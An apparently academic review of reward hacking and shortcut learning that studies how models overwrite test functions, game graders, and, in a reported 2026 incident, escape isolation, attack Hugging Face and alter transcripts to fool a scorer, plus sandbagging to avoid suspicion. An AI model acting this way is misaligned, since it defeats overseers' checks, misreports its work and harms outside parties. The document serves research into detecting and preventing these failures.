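A model can tamper with its evaluator and still show little sign of thinking about evaluation. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested this. Wu and Tang chose models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard, so that earlier training of that kind would not explain any cheating.

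In all five runs, both models started cheating, mostly stopped, and then started again. In roughly the first 10 training steps, many attempts replaced the test function, but with genuine checks that the model's own program then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. After that they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that always passed. After training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9% when they had access to the test function. Without that access, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions trained without a way to cheat.

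Wu and Tang attribute the return of cheating to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to cheating sooner under lower limits.

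The training method can account for much of this without any strategy on the model's part. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, 16 in all, and reinforces those that score above average. If a share $p$ of the attempts earn the full reward and the rest only compile, each successful attempt gets an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which sets how strongly training reinforces it. A single cheat among 16 attempts, with no honest success, gets an advantage of 3.9. If eight honest solutions also succeed, the same cheat gets only 0.9, and the honest solutions share in the reinforcement.

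Even the early cheating may have been imitation rather than an attempt to cheat. Programmers often write tests beneath their code, and a model that imitated them would overwrite the test function with genuine checks, as these models did. Training could then have selected the variants that happened to pass. Wu and Tang suggest instead that the honest phase indirectly refined the model's understanding of which outputs pass. Their experiments on scarcity fit either explanation.

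To look for internal signs of what the models were doing, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts, which they called shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness. The sentences in a pair differed only in the concept. They recorded the network's internal activations $h$ at the end of each sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network, and averaged the differences over 60 pairs:

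$$d=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)$$

Projecting the activations from a programming attempt onto the direction $d$ gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Each direction correctly ordered the 20 held-out pairs. The directions hardly changed during training, so Wu and Tang could use the ones from the original models throughout.

The shortcut score rose along with the cheating and separated cheating attempts from others with an AUC of 97.0 (chance is 50). Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. The deception score rose only modestly, and its values for cheating and honest attempts overlapped a lot. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed mostly flat in Llama. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a deliberate or evaluator-aware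 strategy.

That would put these models closer to the Lego agent than to o3's late checkpoint. But "shortcut" here means gaming a measure, rather than using a cue like the hospital's mark. In one of the pairs, both sentences mention an evaluator that checks for refusal keywords. In one sentence, the conclusion is that including the keywords is enough to score well, and in the other, that the answer should actually be safe. Subtracting the two removes much of what they share, including the evaluator, and leaves the difference between gaming the measure and respecting its purpose. A high score on this direction therefore suggests something close to reward hacking, and it fits a model that takes its evaluator into account at least as well as one that doesn't.

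The weak result for evaluation awareness is also less informative than it looks. A grader scored every attempt in training, so a model that was equally aware of this throughout would have similar evaluation-awareness scores whether it cheated or not. The model cheated by replacing the evaluator function. It may have done this by habit, without representing what the function was for, but the directions can't establish that. The cheating attempts were also distinguished by the presence of test code, and none of the three controls tested whether the shortcut direction partly responded to that code.

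Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score to reduce the reward of suspect attempts, which lowered cheating to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and 15.1% in Llama. This shows that the score is useful for detecting cheating, but it doesn't establish what the model represents. They describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, which all attempts at a problem share, so it is unclear where in an attempt they read the signal. They present the set-up as a controlled stress test and leave open how far it applies to larger models.

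### Evidence from larger models

Ngo and colleagues described the more worrying possibility before there was much evidence for it. They use "situational awareness" for a policy's ability to identify which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, such as how its supervisors train it and what they want to see, and to use that knowledge in choosing actions. In what they call "situationally aware reward hacking", such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws only where it predicted that nobody would notice. For example, it might tell only lies that its developers' tools could not expose.

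When they wrote, the evidence was mostly about what models knew. An early version of GPT-4, for example, scored 85% on a set of questions about its own architecture and training. But a model can have such knowledge without using it to choose actions, and they presented their argument as a hypothesis about future systems.

By 2025, METR had an example from a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scorer compared the program's output and running time with those of a reference solution. The program searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the step needed to measure the time correctly. In a code comment, o3 wrote that outside the scorer, the program would switch the timing step back on and do the real computation. Because the program's behaviour depends on whether the scorer is running it, it is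 hard to explain as a habit that o3 would follow regardless of who was checking.

METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. So o3 could recognise the cheating afterwards, but this doesn't show that the same judgement influenced its choice of plan. In a sample of o3's private reasoning that OpenAI provided, the flagged cases contained reasoning about the hack similar to what o3 described in its output. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were in line with what users wanted. Rogero's report quotes a 2026 benchmark study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often framing the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model can therefore reason about an exploit without classing it as cheating.

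Reward hacking by o3 appears to have depended on how much of the scorer it could see. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could read the whole scoring function. Seeing the function may have made exploits easier to find or led the model to think of them. However, the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so visibility may not fully explain the difference.

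Some of the behavior METR saw is not evidence that agents had an accurate model of the evaluator. In many runs of one task about programming contests, agents wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled it. The agents may have carried over a habit that was useless in this task, or reasoned from a false belief about the task.

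Later cases give clearer signs of models investigating how they are scored. Rogero describes an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on, then looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This comes close to what Ngo and colleagues described, since the model chose its behaviour by predicting whether it would be detected.

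The most extensive evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a given weakness and retrieve a piece of data (the flag) as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had a general method for producing valid flags.

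The agents could have submitted those flags, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also inspect their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, but the agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate and to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary that the most common motive for the attack in the agents' reasoning was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer.

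This resembles the experiment with invented documents, except that nobody planned it. A habit reinforced by the actual scorer would have led the agents to submit a valid flag, which would have been accepted. Their behavior makes sense only if they believed in a check that the scorer did not perform. There was no comparison group with the opposite belief, and METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without some representation of the evaluator.

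The agents focused mostly on the scorer rather than the people behind it. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to alter transcripts. Modelling a grader and modelling one's designers are separate abilities, and a system may use one without the other.

These observations come from evaluations, so they are cases of task gaming, and we can't tell from them alone what training rewarded. Training may have contributed to the July incident. Rogero says that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months while OpenAI continued to train them, and Greenblatt says that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

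A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it has a model of its evaluator. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions apparently came without any stated reasoning about the grader. The team also found that stated reasoning often doesn't match the model's final action, so they preferred to measure how its behaviour changes with its beliefs.

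### What carries over to new tasks

If a model has learned to skip difficult tests, that habit won't help it with an evaluator that doesn't use tests, just as a classifier's ability to recognise X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital didn't help it with X-rays from Indiana. But if a model has learned to find out what an evaluator rewards and then provide it, it can do the same with tasks and evaluators that weren't part of its training.

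Højmark's team compares reward-seeking with the pneumonia classifier and the CoinRun agent, as cases where a system produces the right output for the wrong reason. It describes the reward process as another proxy that a model can track. The comparison holds, but this proxy is unusual because what the grader rewards agrees, by definition, with the training score on every example, while the hospital's mark predicted the labels only at certain hospitals. A model that predicts its grader correctly therefore does well on any new data that the same grader scores, so the standard test for a shortcut would not reveal the reward-seeking.

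A model that works for its grader's approval should fail in different situations from one that relies on a dataset shortcut. If the grader is mistaken, the model will aim at what looks correct to the grader. If nobody is checking, or the model believes so, nothing ties its behaviour to what the designers want. A model that treats approval as a means to some other end would have no reason to keep earning it once the grader could no longer affect that end. Good results at a new hospital are evidence that a network has learned more than the old hospital's marks, but good results on a new graded test are much weaker evidence that a model isn't working for the grade.

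There is some evidence that learning to exploit one evaluator makes models more responsive to evaluators in general. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested it on coding style, which is unrelated to cheating, and found an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Redwood had also trained a version of Kimi K2.5 to hack its rewards, but that model moved far less. The effect therefore depends on more than whether a model has had such training, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

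The earlier experiment by Denison's group suggested the same conclusion, though there one exploit led only to other exploits. Claims that exploits lead to other kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying to users or sabotaging research, need separate evidence, because a model that acts only to get a high score has no obvious reason to do things that don't raise its score.

Some evidence of that broader spread exists. Rogero reports that Anthropic found large increases in deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research in models that had learned to reward hack. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, which were less like the chats used in that training.

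*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found much less in GPT-4o. Its researchers fine-tuned one copy on examples of reward hacking in programming tasks and compared it with a copy that had not learned to hack. Both scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. But an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the copy trained on hacks, even on prompts where its answers looked fine. They call this suggestive evidence of an early warning, though a change in activation can't show that worse behaviour would have followed.

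The two results are compatible, because they come from different models, training methods and tests. GPT-4o learned from ready-made examples of hacking, while Anthropic's models learned to hack through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen 3 to carry hacking from one programming problem to another, which suggests that how far hacking spreads also varies between model families. No one has yet separated these factors in a single experiment.

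The "toxic persona" result suggests that exploits could spread without any model of the evaluator. If training on hacks strengthens a general tendency to act like an unscrupulous character, the model may misbehave even when its output isn't scored. A reward-seeking model would instead misbehave in ways that depend on what it believes the grader rewards. One could distinguish the two by applying the belief-changing test to a model that has learned to hack, and measuring lies or sabotage instead of coding style. If the misbehaviour stayed the same however the documents described the grader, a model of the evaluator would not be sustaining it.

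## When a shortcut in the data becomes an exploit

When a language model trains against a reward model, a dataset shortcut can lead to an exploit. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, so it can pick up a shortcut just as the pneumonia network did. But its output is also the language model's training signal, so the language model earns more reward by producing more of whatever cue the shortcut relies on. This causal link is a closer connection than any resemblance between an X-ray classifier and a Lego-stacking arm.

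### How a cue passes from raters to a policy

Reward models commonly learn from a pairwise preference loss. For a prompt $x$, let $y^w$ be the answer that a rater preferred and $y^l$ the one that the rater rejected. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers the first answer. Training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The data record which answer won but not why, so the reward model can lower its loss with any feature that winners tend to share.

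Suppose longer answers in the dataset are often better because they contain more of what people asked for, and the long answer wins 60% of comparisons with a short one. A reward model that detects only whether an answer is long or short minimises its loss by scoring long answers $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than short ones, which correctly reflects the 60% win rate in the data.

The policy then trains against this score, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty is $1/\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence, the best policy is

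$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by $1.5^{\beta}$. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, $\beta$ is 10 and the factor is about 58. A policy that wrote long answers 10% of the time before training would write them 86.5% of the time afterward, whether or not the extra words added information.

In this example, a perfect judge would pick the same winners as the raters did, so the reward model has learned a shortcut from correct labels. The judge would score the policy's padded answers lower than the reward model does, so the policy has learned an exploit. The designers notice the problem in the policy's answers, but it comes from the faulty rule in the reward model.

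If raters had instead mistaken length for quality, the judge would reverse some of their choices. The reward model's reliance on length would then be an exploit of wrong labels even before any policy was trained against that model.

Agreement with the user is a cue that a model could learn by either route. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had an AI grader rate how much each answer agreed with the user, then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed less from the share in which it agreed more. The difference was 10.6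 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with true claims. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters favoured agreement by over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can correctly reward agreement with true claims and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. A reward model that applied this link to false claims would be using a shortcut. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, whereas Community Alignment's raters favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. For designers who want users to hear the truth, many of those Chatbot Arena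 votes are wrong labels.

Researchers disagree about whether raters or reward models are more to blame. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, place the fault with the raters. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure described above.) They consider prompts that express a false belief. If a reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, they prove, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score if and only if

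$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]>0$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P$ is the chance that a rater prefers the answer named first. Because the formula averages log-odds, a strong preference in a few pairs can outweigh a weak one in many. For example, if agreement gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, the log-odds add up to 1.8 minus 4.6, and the reward model favours correction.

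To measure whether reward models favor agreement or correction, one study generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is a feature of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. But their theory rules out a shortcut by assumption, because it assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preference. They also didn't measure what raters would have preferred on the prompts they tested. The experiment therefore supports the last step of their account, from reward model to policy, but doesn't show why the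 reward models favoured sycophancy.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute longer answers mainly to the reward model. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three preference datasets, in which longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones. Even so, on WebGPT, a set of questions with human-rated answers, the correlation between the reward model's score and length was 0.72. Training a policy against that score raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When the team compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length that predicted the raters' choices.

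Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting policy's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. The raters were language models and may have favoured length. Because they preferred the longer answers, the study is stronger evidence that a cue passes from the data to the reward model and then to the policy than that the answers got worse.

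### Sudoku grids that end in 7

To show that answers get worse, researchers need a task with a known correct result. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) used Sudoku in an early controlled demonstration. A small language model received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid 81-number grid and had to write the rest. Its reward came from a second network, trained to estimate the probability that a grid was valid.

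They built three versions of the reward model's training data, each with a different source of wrongly high reward:

- **Labelling errors.** Of one million grids, half labelled valid, 500 of the "valid" ones actually broke the rules. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.
- **A spurious correlation.** The labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number among their last nine, so a model could tell almost every grid's label from those nine numbers.
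- **Missing outputs.** Every grid ended in 1, so the reward model never saw any other ending.

In all three versions the reward model did well on held-out data, and the policy then earned high rewards for mostly invalid grids.

| Source of wrong rewards | Reward model's test accuracy | Reward during policy training | Valid grids from the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelling errors | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
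| Spurious correlation | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Missing outputs | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The figures for the spurious correlation cover the first 1,500 training steps and come from the counts that Pang and colleagues give.

With the labelling errors, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. Another model, trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Only one in a thousand of its examples was mislabelled, so the errors barely affected it. Reinforcement learning trained the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, which included the mislabelled pattern.

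The spurious correlation is the clearest case of a shortcut turning into an exploit. A valid grid must have nine different numbers at the end, but an invalid grid can have them too. The reward model could rely on this feature because the training data contained almost no invalid grids that had it. The policy then produced many such grids.

An ending that never appears in the data can't correlate with the label, so the reward model could not learn a cue from it. The reward model still wrongly accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with unfamiliar endings, compared with 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model's errors on outputs missing from the data, even when no dataset shortcut is involved.

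Pang and colleagues found the same problems in ordinary language tasks. In one, a network learned from expert annotations to predict whether each word of a translation was free of errors. The experts had marked ellipses ("...") as error-free 98.3% of the time. After training with the network's predictions as its reward, a Chinese-to-English translation model put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its score for overlap with human translations was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 in any run. In another run the model overused the word "conduct", and in one translation, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus.

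A summarisation task shows the effect of outputs missing from a reward model's training data. That data included only summaries of at least seven tokens, and more than 90% of the summaries the policy learned to write were two tokens or shorter. Such short summaries are technically faithful to their articles because they contain almost no claims.

These experiments used small, specialised models, and in the Sudoku task the team tuned the penalty for moving away from the original policy to get the highest reward. The results show that a reward model with 99.9% accuracy can still be a bad training signal, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

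### Treating reward hacking as shortcut learning

More recent work tries to prevent exploits by removing shortcuts from the reward model. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. Their method, PRISM, measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and agreement with the user. When two answers are similar in these features, the modified loss requires a larger gap between their scores, so the reward model has to rely on some other difference between them. A second term penalises any correlation between the scores and the features.

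On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank answers correctly, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 84.7 for a reward model of the same size from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. PRISM also had the best average on a harder test, RM-Bench (71.0, with the next model at 70.1), where its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But reducing the correlation with these known cues did not make it the most accurate model on the most difficult third of RM-Bench, where it scored 46.9% and another model reached 53.0%.

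PRISM also requires someone to decide which features are shortcuts. Ye and colleagues include a helpfulness rating among the features they measure for this purpose, although helpfulness is usually what an assistant's designers want.

CausalRM, introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does not need such a list. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The first part, meant to hold the causes of human preference, determines the reward. The second is meant to hold irrelevant features. An extra network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail.

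To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered accuracy on new pairs from the same source by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. Yang and colleagues call the phrase sycophantic, but it doesn't express agreement with any opinion of the user's, so the experiment tests resistance to a fixed phrase rather than to flattery.

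CausalRM also led to better policies. On maths problems like those in training, a policy trained with it answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. The next-best method reached 72.5%.

The results are stronger evidence that CausalRM works than that it works by isolating what caused the raters' preferences. Its loss pushes whatever predicts preference into the "causal" part and out of the other, and that would include length or a stock phrase as much as the quality of an argument. Limiting how much information the causal part can hold may discourage some cues, but the preference data can't identify which of two equally predictive features caused the raters' choices.

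Another comparison in the same study shows why it matters to separate the reward model's failure from the policy's. InfoRM, an earlier method that also limits the information available to the reward model, ranked maths answers almost as accurately as the standard reward model (66.1% against 67.9%). But the policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before this training. During training, the reward InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy. The reward models' accuracy on existing answers barely predicted this difference between the policies.

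The terms in this literature tend to obscure the distinction. Ye and colleagues say that reward hacking is also called over-optimisation or reward tampering. Yang and colleagues say that it is known in traditional reinforcement learning as goal misgeneralisation or shortcut learning, and describe it as the reward model associating high reward with irrelevant features. In that description the error is in the reward model, although reward hacking usually means that a policy exploits its evaluator. The policy hasn't misgeneralised a correct reward either, because the scores it received were wrong.

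The choice of words also affects which remedy seems appropriate. Tampering means changing the reward or the program that computes it, which a reward model free of shortcuts would not prevent. Pang and colleagues avoided the term "reward hacking" because it includes tampering, which they did not study. *DynaCF* (2026), another paper on shortcuts in reward models, more carefully separates the reward model's learning of a shortcut from the policy training that can then amplify it into reward hacking.

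An evaluator can favour agreement without having learned to do so from comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose written instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony, which they chose as likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge had instructions that played those values down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The effect came from the designers' wording of the instructions, so cleaning up a preference dataset would not have helped.

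Deng and Yang's term "data-induced reward hacking" can apply to dataset shortcuts, which blurs the distinction between shortcuts and exploits. The term covers offline training, in which a language model learns from a fixed set of recorded answers. In direct preference optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, the loss is the same as for a reward model, except that an answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the original model. Nothing grades the model's new answers, so if the raters' choices were correct and the model still learns to pad its answers, it has learned a dataset shortcut in the strict sense, even though the result looks just like an exploit.

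### Shortcuts that an agent can choose to use

A reward model has no opportunity to notice that length is the wrong measure, but an agent building a classifier might notice a shortcut in its data and use it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three machine-learning tasks. The agent received a training set, a public test set and a program that scored predictions on the public set. It could edit only one file and was told to keep improving the score until time ran out. The researchers also had a hidden test set in which the shortcut no longer worked.

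The data were artificial, with 50 numerical features for each sample. In the entity-overlap task, each sample came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent had to predict

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

where $\beta^{\top}x$ depends on the features and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for entity $e$, unrelated to them. The features accounted for about 40% of the variation in $y$, the offset for 40% and noise for the rest. Each entity had four samples in the training set and one in the public test set. A perfect model of the features alone would have a typical error of about 0.77 standard deviations. Averaging the four known values for the same entity reduces the error to about 0.50. The hidden set contains only new entities, so there are no known values to average.

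In the near-duplicate task, which had no entity labels, every public test sample had four almost identical copies in the training set with the same target. An agent that copied the target of the nearest training sample would make no errors on the public set, but the hidden set had no duplicates.

In the no-signal task, a coin flip determined each label, so no honest method could do better than 50% except by luck. An agent could raise its public score only by fitting those particular labels, for example by trying many models and keeping the one that happened to do best. The public test set file included the correct answers, which agents were instructed to use only through the scoring program.

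Seven agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 1,258 runs between them. Two AI judges read the evidence from each run, including its score on the hidden set, and classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% where there was no signal. Across agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in over half of its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

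The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100 samples to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest signal easier to find. The design of the two prediction tasks supports this explanation. With 100 samples, the training set holds only 20 entities or groups of duplicates, so honest methods could achieve little with about 20 distinct sets of features from which to estimate 50 coefficients. On the entity-overlap task, however, the rate did not fall in this way.

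The judges' instructions counted even ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if it produced a solution that did well on the public set and badly on the hidden one, so these rates do not measure deliberate cheating. Nearest-neighbour prediction is a standard technique, and an agent might try it on the near-duplicate task and keep it without realising why it works so well. The basic instructions also said the goal was simply to get the lowest error and did not mention new entities.

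Half of the runs removed much of this ambiguity by warning agents not to count an improvement as a success if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication or entity overlap, and asking them to report the problem. With the warning, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance. In a smaller test, asking agents to record whether each experiment was valid had no clear effect. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it.

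To find out what the agents had noticed, the researchers had a third AI model sort the agents' written comments from the 681 runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
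| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable comments | 6 | 0.9% |

In 404 of these runs (59.3%), the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method but still submitted the solution. That is about a third of all runs, which is a better estimate of how often agents knew what they were using than the headline rate of 57.1%. But an agent that called the shortcut a success may not have regarded it as cheating, especially without the warning.

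The warning changed agents' comments more than their behavior. When an agent used a shortcut both with and without the warning, the share of comments that questioned the method rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it.

Nearly all of this evidence depends on AI judges. The two main judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge, from a company whose models were not among the agents, found a similar overall rate of reward hacking (59.5%). But language models may agree because they make the same mistakes. The researchers collected only 31 human labels, mostly for difficult cases, and each main judge matched the human in 19 of the 25 cases where nobody had answered "unclear". The judges agreed least about the no-signal task, where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The scores provide firmer evidence for the other two tasks. On the hidden set, error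 rose by a median of 1.005 for solutions classified as reward hacking, compared with 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen those scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the solutions classified as reward hacking failed on new data.

### One cue in several roles

In BaitBench, an agent and the predictor it builds rely on the same cue but fail in different ways. The predictor uses an entity's past values, and its answers on the public set are accurate. A judge who regraded those answers would give them the same grades, so the predictor has learned a dataset shortcut. The agent was asked to produce a good predictor, and it submitted one whose score was a misleading guide to its performance on new data. A judge who wanted a predictor for new entities would mark that submission down.

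Nobody trained the agents on these scores, so their behaviour counts as task gaming rather than an exploit of a training signal. If a company used the public score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the same submission, with the same entities and predictor, would earn that reward and count as an exploit.

The designers' intention matters as much as the training set-up. A shop that wants to forecast next month's orders from its existing customers should use each customer's past orders, because the same customers will be back. A forecast built on those records is a shortcut if the shop applies it to people who have never bought anything there. "Shortcut" and "exploit" therefore describe how a particular system uses a cue, given the signal that scores the system and what its designers wanted, so cues such as length, agreement or a customer's identity can't be sorted into shortcuts and exploits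 on their own.

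## Whether the two respond alike to greater capability and to remedies

If dataset shortcuts and exploits have the same cause, a change that weakens one should usually weaken the other. Studies that varied the size of systems, their training data or their evaluators provide a partial test of this, although most looked at only one of the two failures.

### What a better learner should do

In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, a network that read the lungs with 90% accuracy did best by following the hospital's mark, which was right 95% of the time. If a larger network reads the lungs with 99% accuracy, the odds favour the lungs by 99 to 19 when the two disagree, and following the mark raises the network's loss. Because the labels are right, the better network can lower its loss on the scans where the mark is wrong by no longer following it. If the mark were never wrong, like the position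 of the coin in CoinRun, abandoning it would not lower the loss.

When an evaluator rewards length, a better learner has the opposite incentive. A policy that can write longer answers scores higher, and the score gives it no reason to stop. The exception is an exploit that scores lower than doing the task as intended. A more capable Lego agent would probably have stopped flipping the brick, because a finished stack earned more reward. We should therefore expect greater capability to reduce reliance on imperfect cues and to increase exploitation wherever the exploit scores higher than the intended behavior.

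In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the second expectation in four simulations: traffic control, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. Their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the simulation. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

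One sudden drop involved the ramp-blocking exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. Self-driving cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Only networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp, so tests on small networks would not have revealed the exploit.

Forms of capability other than network size also mattered. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, a reward that penalised jerky flying too lightly did harm when training went on for longer, but not when networks grew.

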